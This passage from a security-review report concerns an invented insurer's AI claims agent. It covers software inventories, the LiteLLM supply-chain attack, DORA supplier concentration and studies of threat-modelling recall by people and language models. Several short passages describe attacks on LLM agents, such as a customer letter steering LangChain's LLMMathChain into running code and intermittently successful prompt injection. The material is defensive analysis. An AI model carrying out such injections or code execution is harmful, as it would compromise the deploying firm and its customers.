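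The hash matters because two different packages can have the same name. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes an attack in late 2022 on PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models. PyTorch's test releases needed a package called torchtriton, which was kept in PyTorch's own index. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, and the standard installer installed that copy instead of PyTorch's. An inventory that listed only the name "torchtriton" would not have shown which package was installed.

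The 2021 version of the American guidance asked only for top-level dependencies. CISA now wants all of them, so that the recipient can conclude that a new vulnerability in an unlisted component doesn't affect them. This conclusion is only safe if the inventory is complete, so the guidance asks whoever makes the inventory to mark missing information as either "unknown" or "withheld". A reviewer should treat these differently, since a supplier can release withheld information if the insurer insists, but has to investigate before it can supply what is unknown.

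Another new field records whether the maker produced the inventory before, during or after the build, the step that turns source code into a working program. An inventory made after the build is better evidence about the running system because it lists what ended up in the program, while one made before it may list what the engineers asked for.

Most inventories use one of two formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from OWASP. Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI (2025), accepts SPDX from version 3.0.1 and CycloneDX from version 1.6.

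### What AI inventories add

A list of packages doesn't show the insurer where a model came from or what data its makers trained it on, a criticism that *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) makes of the older standards. CycloneDX and SPDX now have fields for both, but *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that adoption remains limited.

In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a voluntary list of minimum elements for AI inventories, which adds to the ordinary software fields. The list has seven clusters: the inventory itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). CISA's July guidance refers readers to the list and adds no AI fields of its own.

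The table shows how the insurer might fill in some of the fields for provider A's model.

| Field | What it covers | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Which release of which model | Whatever provider A publishes |
| Producer | Companies that trained or adapted the model | Provider A, perhaps others |
| Hash | The weights or model file | Unknown, since only A has the file |
| Lineage | Earlier models from which A developed this one | Whatever A discloses |
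| Training | The methods of training | A link to A's documentation |
| Dataset origin | Sources, collection and labelling | Probably unknown |
| Dataset sensitivity | Whether the data is personal, secret or under copyright | Probably unknown |
| Licence | The terms of use | A link to A's terms |

Without the hash, the insurer can't tell whether provider A has replaced the model and kept the old name. It could ask A to announce every change, but a hosted service may change very often. CISA acknowledges that sending a new inventory each time could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer.

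The insurer can fill in the system cluster itself, including the data flows between components and the outside services that the agent calls. But an inventory can satisfy both sets of guidance and still omit what matters most about an agent. The G7 group considered a field for how much a system decides by itself, which would help to judge the damage from a compromise, but decided against it. So the inventory needn't state that the claims agent can order payments without approval. CISA also lets makers leave out files that aren't code, which could include the agent's standing instructions. A reviewer still needs the access matrix and the data-flow diagram to cover both omissions.

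### Matching an inventory to published vulnerabilities

A vulnerability scanner compares the inventory with a database of published vulnerabilities. It reads each component's identifier, such as pkg:pypi/langchain@0.0.130, which gives the package index, name and version. It then finds the database's entries for that package and reports a match if the version is in the range an entry lists as affected.

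LangChain is a framework for connecting language models to data and tools. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities has an entry for it, CVE-2023-29374, which covers versions up to 0.0.131. Smith and Ingram explain that the flaw is in LangChain's LLMMathChain component and lets an attacker run any code. LLMMathChain uses a language model to turn a mathematical question into Python code, then runs it. Someone who can influence the question may therefore be able to choose what runs.

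Suppose the insurer's agent still contains LangChain 0.0.130 from an early prototype, and the scanner reports a match. If the agent uses LangChain only to assemble prompts, customers' letters can't reach LLMMathChain, and the match is a false alarm for now. But if the agent uses LLMMathChain to add up the repair costs in a letter, a customer could write a letter that makes the insurer's server run the customer's code with the agent account's rights. The inventory is the same in both cases because it lists the package but not which parts the agent uses.

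To settle the question, the reviewer can ask an engineer or look for a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) notice, in which a supplier states whether a vulnerability affects its product. A notice from LangChain's makers wouldn't help here, because only the insurer knows how its agent uses LangChain. A status of "not affected" may also stop being true when an engineer adds a feature. Updating LangChain would be easier than proving for every release that nobody can reach the flaw.

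A clean scan is also weak evidence of safety, partly because vulnerability databases list only published flaws and partly because the inventory may be wrong.

### How accurate are the inventories?

Research published in the same year as CISA's guidance suggests that SBOM data is much less accurate than CISA claims. The guidance's summary of changes states that technology has improved since 2021 "such that recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate".

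The largest of these measurements is *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026). It ran six leading tools on 3,287 real software projects, repeated this a year later and collected 55,444 inventories in total. On average, the tools were less than 13% consistent with each other in detecting packages. At most 20% of the licence information was accurate. Results also differed between versions of the same tool, so a change in the insurer's inventory between March and June may come from an update to the inventory tool rather than a change to the gateway. CISA's fields for the tool's name and version help a reviewer check this.

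Some of the disagreement comes from the files the tools read. A manifest lists the packages a programmer asked for, often without exact versions. A lockfile lists the exact version of every package the installer chose, including indirect dependencies. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) points out that most comparisons of tools used manifests, from which a tool can't reliably work out the indirect dependencies. Low scores in those comparisons may therefore understate how well the tools would do with better input.

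*Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the inventories that three widely used tools, Syft, Trivy and cdxgen, produced for JavaScript and Rust projects, using lockfiles as the reference. The tools disagreed substantially, and more so when a project had no lockfile, in which case they sometimes produced an empty inventory. An empty inventory is particularly dangerous because a scanner finds no matches in it, which a reader may mistake for a sign that the software is safe. None of the tools filled in the supplier's name, although the standards require it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to supply an inventory, and *Mind the Gap* warns that makers who use these tools could breach the Act without noticing.

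The tools may also disagree because nobody has settled what they should count. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) argues that earlier comparisons never defined a "component". For example, if a programmer copies 200 lines from a library into the gateway, the library's bugs may come with them. CISA regards copied code as effectively a dependency, but a tool that reads only manifests and lockfiles won't find it. A review of earlier research, *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), also cites evidence that attackers can manipulate an inventory's contents by confusing the tools' parsers.

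Scanners add their own errors to those in the inventory. *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025) cites work by O'Donoghue and colleagues, who gave different scanners the same inventory and got different results. Even a single scanner gave different results when they changed the inventory's file format.

In the case study in *A Reality Check*, 92.0% of matches were false alarms. At that rate, only about four of every 50 matches from the insurer's scan would need a repair, but somebody would have to examine all 50 to find them. *A Reality Check* reports that tracing which functions call which others removed "a considerable portion" of the false alarms, but some remained, so code that never runs doesn't account for all of them. Tracing these calls automatically is difficult because the main databases often don't name the vulnerable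 function. The 92.0% figure comes from one case study, and the insurer shouldn't use it to dismiss a match it hasn't examined.

These measurements support a limited use of inventories. If a reliable inventory made from a lockfile includes a vulnerable version, the insurer has something specific to investigate. The insurer can conclude much less from finding no match. A reviewer who receives an inventory without its lockfile should ask for the lockfile too.

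### How complete is the documentation of models?

Another weakness of AI inventories is that much of their content comes from what the model's publisher chose to write. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated inventories for models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. It used an OWASP tool that collects each model's public description, licence and configuration. The tool can organise this information but can't supply a data source that the publisher left out. The study also checked that each inventory was valid and had the expected structure, but an inventory can pass both checks without containing anything useful about the training data.

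Earlier evidence suggests that the gaps are uneven. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards, the descriptions that publishers put beside their models on Hugging Face. Publishers filled in the training section most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. A security reviewer would want the sections on limitations and evaluation at least as much as the one on training.

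A company that records the information during training doesn't have to reconstruct it later. *AIBoMGen* argues for building inventories into the tools that developers already use, but notes that most training platforms put ease of use ahead of records that an outsider can verify. The insurer can't record this information for provider A, but it can require the missing fields in its contract. It will probably get the version and licence more easily than the sources of the data.

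### The LiteLLM compromise

An attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 shows how useful an inventory is in practice. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, attackers published a malicious version, 1.82.7, on PyPI, and 13 minutes later they published another, 1.82.8. Both collected passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* gives 46 minutes. Willison (2026) reports 46,996 downloads in that time. The number of victims is probably smaller, since automated systems may download the same package many times.

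An inventory taken the day before the attack would have shown the insurer that it was running LiteLLM 1.82.6. LiteLLM has since checked that version and found it clean, so a scanner would have had no reason to warn of the attack. A reviewer could still have noticed that the whole gateway relied on one outside package, which handled every prompt and could read the login keys for both providers. That would have been a reason to limit what the gateway's machine could reach and to control how new versions of LiteLLM got onto it.

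A scanner would also have missed the attack while it was happening if it relied on OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026). This entry in a public vulnerability database appeared at 16:15, more than five and a half hours after the first malicious upload, so an inventory listing LiteLLM 1.82.8 would not have matched it before then. The entry's alias in a separate list of malicious packages may have appeared sooner.

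A mistake by the attackers led to the discovery. The malicious code in 1.82.8 started a new copy of Python, which ran the same code and started another copy, until a user's machine crashed (InfoQ, 2026). The user, Callum McMahon of the software company FutureSearch, reported it. The researcher Andrej Karpathy noted that without this mistake, the theft could have continued unnoticed for much longer.

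Once the version numbers were public, a company with reliable inventories could search them for LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 and find every affected program in minutes, including those that had LiteLLM only because another package depended on it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depended directly on LiteLLM. At the time of the attack, 88% of them allowed a malicious version to be installed. FutureSearch didn't trace the packages that depended on those, so the true reach was larger.

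The insurer would need its old inventories for this search. Suppose it rebuilt the gateway at 11:00 that morning and got version 1.82.8, then rebuilt it at 15:00, after PyPI had blocked the malicious versions, and got 1.82.6. That evening's inventory would show no malicious version, although the attackers could already have the insurer's keys. CISA wants a new inventory for every version, and this example is a good reason to keep the old ones. For companies without old inventories, LiteLLM published scripts that search build logs for the two malicious versions.

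An inventory couldn't have shown the insurer what the attackers took. The malicious code searched whatever machine it ran on for keys, database passwords and cloud credentials, so the insurer would have to list and replace every secret on the gateway's machine, including the keys for providers A and B. If the insurer cancelled both keys before it had new ones, the agent would stop, even if both providers were working normally.

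The attackers also got in through a tool that an inventory of the finished product wouldn't list. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy to scan for security problems. LiteLLM hadn't pinned Trivy to a specific version, so the pipeline picked up a compromised one. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so the compromised Trivy could read the passwords for publishing LiteLLM. The attackers then apparently uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI. LiteLLM's inventory would list the packages inside LiteLLM, but not Trivy, which only scans the code during the build. (Trivy also makes inventories, and is one of the three tools in *Mind the Gap*.) To find this weakness from documents, a reviewer would need an inventory and an access matrix for the supplier's build pipeline.

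Users who had "pinned" LiteLLM to an exact version didn't receive the malicious versions. LiteLLM's ready-made gateway image, which pins its dependencies, was unaffected. An inventory may not show whether a version is pinned, because it can list 1.82.6 either way, so the reviewer should ask to see the manifest or lockfile. Dholakia and Jaff also plan to wait before adopting new versions of the packages they use. Even a one-day delay would have protected the insurer from this attack, but the insurer would then need an exception for urgent security fixes.

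### Supplier registers and the EU's list of critical providers

A company's own inventory doesn't show how many other companies use the same supplier. Financial supervisors in the EU can find out from the registers required by the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must record their contracts with technology suppliers in these registers. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025), the registers identify which suppliers support each firm's "critical or important functions". If the invented insurer were in the EU, its register would list provider A, provider B and the company that runs its identity provider.

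The European Supervisory Authorities, three EU bodies for banking, insurance and securities markets, combine the registers and designate the most important suppliers as critical. HSF Kramer, another law firm, identifies Article 31 of DORA as the source of the method. The article has four criteria:

- how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, given the number and total assets of the firms that use it
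- how important those firms are to the financial system
- how far firms rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, including through subcontractors
- how hard it would be to replace the supplier

Suppliers can object before the final decision. The authorities published their first list, which has 19 companies, on 18 November 2025, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* mentions Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data-centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms. Sikder (2026), in *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings*, gives the same total in an April report on the authorities' work in 2025.

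The list includes no company whose main business is AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop models, but their role as cloud suppliers is enough to explain their designation. The list may understate the role of AI developers, because a bank that uses a developer's model through a cloud company's service has its contract with the cloud company. The developer may then appear only as a subcontractor or not at all.

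PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* explains that about 30 supervisors would begin overseeing the designated companies in 2026, and that other suppliers can apply to join the list. Financial firms remain responsible for their own dependencies, so the insurer can't treat a supplier's designation as proof of its reliability.

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also warned that reliance on a small number of AI suppliers could spread disruption across the financial system, especially if firms couldn't switch quickly. In a survey published by the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in November 2024, the three most common suppliers of models made up 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from the major economies, reported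 in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI use. It used dependence on a few suppliers of generative AI as its case study.

### Computing concentration for ten firms

In a hypothetical example, ten insurers have 30 critical services that need a language model, and each service uses provider A, B or C. A supervisor can add up the entries in their registers as follows.

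| Firm | Services using A | Services using B | Services using C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **All** | **12** | **9** | **9** | **30** |

Provider A supplies 12 of the 30 critical services, or 40%, and providers B and C supply 30% each. If the supervisor counted firms instead of services, the three suppliers would look equally important, because each serves seven of the ten firms. Neither count reflects the firms' size. If firm 1 insured more people than the other nine together, provider A would matter more than its 40% share suggests. This is why DORA's criteria include the assets and importance of a supplier's customers.

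The share also doesn't account for backups. If four of the services that use A can switch to B and have tested the switch, losing A stops only eight services, or 27%.

Suppose that providers A and B both run their models at site X, the shared site in the insurer's fault tree. Losing X stops the 12 services that use A and the 9 that use B, or 21 of 30 (70%). The four backups also fail because they rely on B. Each of the ten firms loses at least one critical service. A supervisor using only the table would report 40% as the largest share and not mention X.

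X is missing because the firms have no contract with it. DORA's register has a place for subcontractors behind critical services, but a firm can enter only the names its supplier agrees to give it. Even if both providers name the site, the supervisor, like the insurer's reviewer, has to recognise that the two names refer to the same place. Outsiders similarly couldn't confirm whether the overlapping AI outages of September 2026 had a common cause.

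Supervisors have more power over designated suppliers. Morgan Lewis notes that they can assess how such a supplier handles subcontracting, so if provider A were designated, they could examine its dependence on X. They might also find X by asking its owner which AI providers run their models there, if the owner is one of the designated data-centre operators.

A supplier register is even less likely to reveal a shared dependency like LiteLLM. Anyone can install the free version without signing a contract, so all ten firms could run it in their gateways without any of them listing it in a register. The supervisor would need the firms' software inventories to find it.

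## How many known flaws do such reviews find?

The insurer's flaws are invented, so they can't show how much a reviewer would miss in an unfamiliar system. To measure that, researchers give people or programs a system's documents and compare the findings with a separate list of the system's problems. Recall is the share of the listed problems that the reviewer found, and precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that are correct. For example, if a system has 50 problems and a reviewer reports 20, of which 15 are real, recall is 30% and precision is 75%.

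Both figures depend on who wrote the list and on what counts as a match. The experiments below used very different lists. All the experiments concern threat modelling, so they provide no figures for reading access matrices or dependency lists.

### Students using STRIDE

Scandariato and colleagues measured recall, precision and effort when students applied STRIDE to a newspaper publisher's system. The study ran for three years with 57 master's students. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams received about 50 pages of documents covering the system's goals, users, 30 typical uses and software design. The students had attended lectures on STRIDE and had a catalogue of threat trees. Each team chose all or part of the system, drew a data-flow diagram and searched it for threats. The teams spent an average of 25 person-hours, about half of them writing up their findings.

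The list of problems came from the same catalogue. Two security experts decided which of its threats applied to the system, about 60 for each team. A team got credit for a threat if it described one realistic example, even if the threat affected several parts of the diagram.

On average, a team found 21 of these threats, overlooked 39 and reported 5 incorrect ones. Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36. Teams found about 1.8 correct threats per person-hour, or 0.9 when the researchers included time spent writing.

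Results varied widely between teams, with one finding 53 of 55 threats and another 8 of 60. The best team worked on the smallest diagram, but other teams with small diagrams did poorly, and spending more hours didn't lead to more correct threats. An owner who commissions a single review therefore can't tell from the hours spent whether the team missed many threats. The reviewers may not know either. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and the researchers concluded that the students didn't realise how many threats they had missed. Teams that rated the search as harder tended to find more.

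In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version of the system to which they had added login checks and access rules. Their diagrams were about three times as large, and they spent 74 hours on average. Precision was 0.76, recall was 0.31 and output fell to 0.5 correct threats an hour. Four teams are too few to establish a decline, and only one expert marked their work. But recall was low again, so the low recall of the first two years doesn't look like chance.

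These figures don't capture how the third-year teams' security requirements improved after they used STRIDE. In the requirements they wrote beforehand, all four teams assumed that users would log in somehow. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and protection for passwords in transit. There was no comparison group, so a second look without STRIDE might have helped too.

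The catalogue also limits what the recall figure can mean. The marking rules counted a real threat as incorrect if it wasn't in the catalogue. The catalogue predates language-model agents, so a team could have scored 100% without knowing about prompt injection.

### Does the version of STRIDE matter?

Reviewers can apply STRIDE to each element of a diagram, as in the insurer's example, or to each interaction, such as the agent sending an order to the payment service. In 2018, Tuma and Scandariato compared the two versions in a controlled experiment with 110 students. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) reports a repeat of the experiment with 45 students, who analysed a home monitoring system.

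| Average per team | 2018, by element | 2018, by interaction | 2022, by element | 2022, by interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Incorrect threats | 14.2 | 15 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Precision | 62% | 58% | 40% | 43% |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |

Neither experiment found a significant difference between the versions in precision or output per hour, but the versions may still differ. Mbaka and Tuma tested separately whether the versions were equally good and couldn't confirm it. The 2018 experiment did find a significant difference in recall, which the replication didn't measure.

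The students in 2022 worked mostly in pairs and had about two hours, while those in 2018 worked in teams of three to five and had about four hours. These differences probably explain much of the drop in correct threats. Strict marking also lowered precision in 2022, because a threat without a description or a stated assumption counted as incorrect even if the student had put it in the right place. One team listed 70 threats, of which 7 were correct.

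In both groups of the replication, the number of correct threats per team ranged from 0 to 10. The group averages differed by far less than that, so choosing a good reviewer probably matters more for the insurer than choosing a version of STRIDE.

### Two teams of experts, two different lists

Students might miss threats that professionals would catch. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) gave seven participants from the car industry (six experienced, one a trainee) the design of a phone app that updates a vehicle's software. A team of three used ordinary STRIDE, and a team of four used eSTRIDE, in which reviewers first decide what is most worth protecting and then look only for threats to it. Each team had six hours.

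The STRIDE team found 12 correct threats and the eSTRIDE team found 13, but only 6 were the same. Together they found 19 different threats, so each team missed about a third of them.

The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many threats there were in total. The STRIDE team found 6 of the eSTRIDE team's 13 threats, or 46%. If it found the same share of all threats, its 12 were 46% of the total, which would be

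12 × 13 / 6 = 26

On this estimate, both teams missed seven threats. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. The method assumes that every threat is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. If some threats are obvious to everybody, the overlap grows and the estimate is too low. But eSTRIDE is designed to skip less important parts of the system, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. The figure of 26 is therefore only a reason to doubt that the combined list was complete.

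Neither team reported a threat that the researchers judged wrong, so both had a precision of 100%. However, the STRIDE team also described 15 threats too vaguely for anyone to judge, such as "The phone can be hacked." If these count as failures, its precision is 12 out of 27, or 44%.

The eSTRIDE team found eight high-priority threats, including all four that the STRIDE team found. Only one team used each method, so the difference may come from the people rather than the methods. Tuma and colleagues suspected that team dynamics explained some of the differences in how the two groups worked.

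Reviewers seem to agree much more on whether a listed threat is correct than on which threats to list. The two experts who marked the first two years of student reports disagreed on fewer than 4% of 260 threats. The insurer can use this by asking two people to review the documents separately and compare their lists only at the end. If they work together from the start, they may overlook the same threats, and the insurer can't use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many threats they missed.

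### A language model as the reviewer

Software can produce a list of threats much faster than a team can. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (May 2026), Adamov, Fucci and colleagues compared two programs that do this. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool applies fixed rules to a data-flow diagram. ThreMoLIA, which the researchers' own team developed, gives a language model (OpenAI's GPT-5 in this study) the diagram and catalogues of threats to ordinary software and to AI.

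They tested the programs on two applications deliberately built with vulnerabilities for people to practise finding. AzureGoat is a set of cloud services with 7 known vulnerabilities. VulnBank is a banking application with 63, of which 10 are in an AI customer service feature. The programs received diagrams and descriptions of the applications but not the lists of vulnerabilities. An expert then marked a vulnerability as covered if at least one generated threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

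| Application | Program and input | Vulnerabilities covered |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 (56%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, data-flow diagram only | 46 of 63 (73%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, some project documents added | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, more documents added | 52 of 63 (83%) |
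| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, the last two results combined | 58 of 63 (92%) |

With its best configurations, ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 vulnerabilities (93%), and Microsoft's tool covered 39 (56%). ThreMoLIA covered all ten AI vulnerabilities, and Microsoft's tool missed them all. On the other 60, ThreMoLIA covered 55 and Microsoft's tool covered 39, so the AI vulnerabilities explain only part of the gap.

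The 93% includes a combined result, so comparing it with a single run of Microsoft's tool isn't fair, as Adamov and colleagues acknowledge. Without combining results, ThreMoLIA's best total is 61 of 70, or 87%. The language model was also inconsistent. Both sets of threats covered the same 48 vulnerabilities, but the first also covered six that the second missed, and the second covered four that the first missed. With more documents, the model found some vulnerabilities it had previously missed but missed others it had previously found. Someone using such a tool should run it several times with different inputs and merge the lists.

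GPT-5 may also have seen both applications in its training data, since they are public and people have written about how to attack them. The researchers renamed the applications to reduce this risk, but a model could still recognise a familiar arrangement of parts. A private system with known vulnerabilities would make a better test.

According to Adamov and colleagues, a 2026 benchmark by Van Landuyt and others judged language-model tools against threat models made by experts and novices, and found that no way of prompting was best in every case. Such a comparison is limited because the experts' threat models may be incomplete. Using a list of planted vulnerabilities avoids this problem but introduces others.

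### Why 36% and 93% are not comparable

The students' recall of 36% and ThreMoLIA's 93% are shares of different things, so they don't show that a language model reviews documents nearly three times as well as people do.

The students' score is a share of the threats in a catalogue that could apply to the system. Many of those threats might never have turned into a working attack. ThreMoLIA's score is a share of vulnerabilities that somebody had built into an application. The same review can score badly by the first measure and well by the second. Suppose that 60 catalogue threats apply to the insurer's system and that ten of them correspond to real vulnerabilities. A reviewer lists 22 of the 60, including nine of those ten:

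| Measure | Calculation | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Threats from the catalogue | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Real vulnerabilities | 9 of 10 | 90% |

The rules for giving credit differed too. The students had to describe a realistic attack, and markers treated vague threats as incorrect. In the test of ThreMoLIA, one broad threat could cover several vulnerabilities. For example, if a program warns that VulnBank doesn't check what users type, an expert might reasonably count that warning towards every flaw that unchecked input causes.

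The second study also didn't count false alarms. Adamov and colleagues had ThreMoLIA remove threats it classified as invented, and they treated the rest as valid even when no known vulnerability matched. They argue that the number of valid threats one can think of has no upper limit. Treating unmatched threats as valid makes sense for a designer, who may want to guard against an attack that isn't possible yet. But if the insurer has to check each warning, a list of 80 with 58 useful warnings is far more useful than a list of 800 with 58, and both would get the same score.

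In a fair comparison, people and programs would get the same documents and the same amount of time, and a grader would score all the findings without knowing whether a person or a program produced them.

### Naming an attack and showing that it works

A high coverage score could still mislead the insurer, because a program can list an attack without evidence that it would succeed.

The data-flow diagram doesn't show whether the insurer's lookup tool is vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field and the program passes them on to the database. The tool puts a claim number into a database query. An attacker could add commands to the query if the programmer pasted the number into its text, but not if the programmer sent the number separately, because the database would then treat it as data. The diagram has the same arrow from the tool to the database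 in both cases.

Suppose ten companies have identical diagrams and two of them made the mistake. A reviewer who warns all ten about SQL injection has a recall of 100%, because both faulty systems got a warning. The precision is only 20%, and the warnings don't show which two companies have the problem. A penetration tester could find out by sending each company's tool a suitable claim number and watching the response.

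Researchers could check how much this matters by repairing the faults in VulnBank's code and running ThreMoLIA again. Most of the repairs wouldn't change the diagram, so ThreMoLIA would probably list much the same threats. Every threat that had counted as a match for a repaired fault would then describe an attack that no longer works.

The documents can't show that the lookup tool has an SQL injection vulnerability, but the warning is still useful if the reviewer words it as a request to check how the tool builds its queries. An engineer with the code can probably do that in minutes.

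Some findings need less checking. If the documents list every payment limit, they are enough to establish a design flaw such as the insurer's missing daily total. Exposure to prompt injection is also visible in the diagram, which may partly explain why ThreMoLIA did so well on VulnBank's AI vulnerabilities.

### Smaller models and specialised training

The insurer may not want to send its architecture documents to an outside company, since they would help an attacker. It could instead run a small language model on its own machines. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight such models, some of which had extra training in cybersecurity or telecommunications. The models had to assign written descriptions of six threats to 5G phone networks to the right STRIDE categories. They did not have to find the threats themselves.

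The researchers tried 52 combinations of model and settings and scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall into one figure:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They then lowered the score for answers they couldn't use, such as empty or self-contradictory ones. The best combination scored 69%, choosing 11 of the 14 correct labels and 7 wrong ones. A program that assigned all six categories to every threat without reading anything would choose 36 labels, including all 14 correct ones, and score 56%. Only eight of the 52 combinations scored higher than that program would.

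Extra training in security or telecommunications didn't consistently help. None of the models responded that it was unsure, so a user wouldn't know which answers to check. The test covered only six threats, and each label moves the score by several points, but the results are poor enough to make small models of this kind a bad choice for unsupervised reviews.

A broader study, *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025), tested five models, including GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The models did well at recalling facts and identifying known vulnerabilities, but much worse at evaluating an architecture or designing a secure system. This suggests that they are better at naming a familiar attack than at judging whether it matters in a particular system. Current models may well do better, since these studies used small models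 or ones that newer versions have replaced.

### Reviews with missing documents

In most of these experiments, the documents described the system reasonably well. *From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2026) examines what a language model can do when the documents don't. The researchers' program, ASTRAL, reconstructs a system's architecture from whatever is available and then looks for threats. They tested it on a municipal heating system, a medical system and a solar power installation, with ten runs for each setting.

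One part of the experiment compared runs that used diagrams and text with runs that used text alone. A trust boundary counted as valid if it was consistent with the documented connections and divisions between parts of the system. Without diagrams, the average number of valid boundaries fell from 5.1 to 3.9 for the heating system, from 4.8 to 4.1 for the medical system and from 6.5 to 3.7 for the solar installation. The drops for the heating system and the solar installation were statistically significant at a 10% threshold, which is more lenient than the usual 5%.

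This is some evidence that diagrams help a language model. It doesn't show whether they help people, and it doesn't measure recall, because the researchers had no correct list of boundaries to compare with. A higher count isn't necessarily better. When the researchers increased the randomness of the model's answers, the heating system's average rose to 7.5 and the medical system's to 7.9. The extra boundaries may be real, or the model may have made some of them up.

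ASTRAL also fills gaps in the documents. Those for the medical system didn't describe how devices and users prove their identity, so the model inferred a plausible arrangement. Fourteen security practitioners found the program useful and reliable overall. But if the insurer's documents don't describe a login between the agent and the model gateway, a model may add one because most systems have it, and the reviewer would then approve an unprotected connection. Anything the model inferred needs a label, and someone has to confirm it before the reviewer relies on it.

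### Whether anyone can use the findings

A review can have high recall and still lead to few repairs if its readers can't tell what to do. Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka (2024), in *I'm Getting Information that I Can Act on Now*, interviewed 15 practitioners, mostly software engineers and security experts, about reports from Microsoft's tool and OWASP's Threat Dragon. Both reports covered a healthcare system that stores vaccination records. The practitioners found both inadequate for making decisions with confidence. Some entries in the Threat Dragon report were described only as "A generic tampering threat". The practitioners most wanted specific descriptions of threats and possible remedies, then a good way to prioritize the threats.

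Newer programs write far more detail, which can take a long time to check. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon Web Services that reads an application's source code as well as its documentation and produces trees of possible attacks. Across seven sample applications, it generated an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. If a person needed five minutes to check each step, one application would take 20 hours, nearly as long as the student teams spent on their entire analysis.

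Language models rated the quality of the threats, trees and remedies at between 0.63 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. They judged only 29% of the links between attack steps and a public catalogue of techniques to be defensible. A single request to the same underlying model raised that to 63%, so the fault lay in the program that did the matching. Because these ratings cover only what the system wrote, they can't show which threats it left out, the information an owner most needs when deciding whether to trust a short list.

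### Comparing a review with a penetration test

None of these experiments included a penetration test of the system under review, so they can't show how much the findings of the two methods overlap, either for AI systems or for ordinary software. VulnBank comes closest because a tester could exploit its vulnerabilities in the running application, but a tester with only a week might not find them all.

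To make the comparison, the insurer could give the documents to a reviewer and a copy of the system to a tester, and keep the two from talking until both had finished. Suppose the reviewer reports 20 problems, the tester demonstrates 12 vulnerabilities, and five appear on both lists. Measured against the tester's findings, the review's recall is 5 out of 12, or 42%.

The review's precision is harder to calculate, because somebody would have to investigate each of the 15 problems that only the reviewer reported. Some may be false alarms, but others may be real flaws that the tester had no time or permission to try. The seven problems that only the tester found are probably mostly bugs in code or configuration that no reviewer could have found in the documents. If all seven are, the review caught all five of the tester's findings that were visible in the documents. The 42% recall would then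 understate how well the reviewer did, but it would still show how much a team could miss by skipping the test.

An agent makes the tester's results less certain too, because a language model can respond differently to the same letter. Suppose a prompt injection succeeds in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries it ten times has only an 18% chance of seeing it work:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

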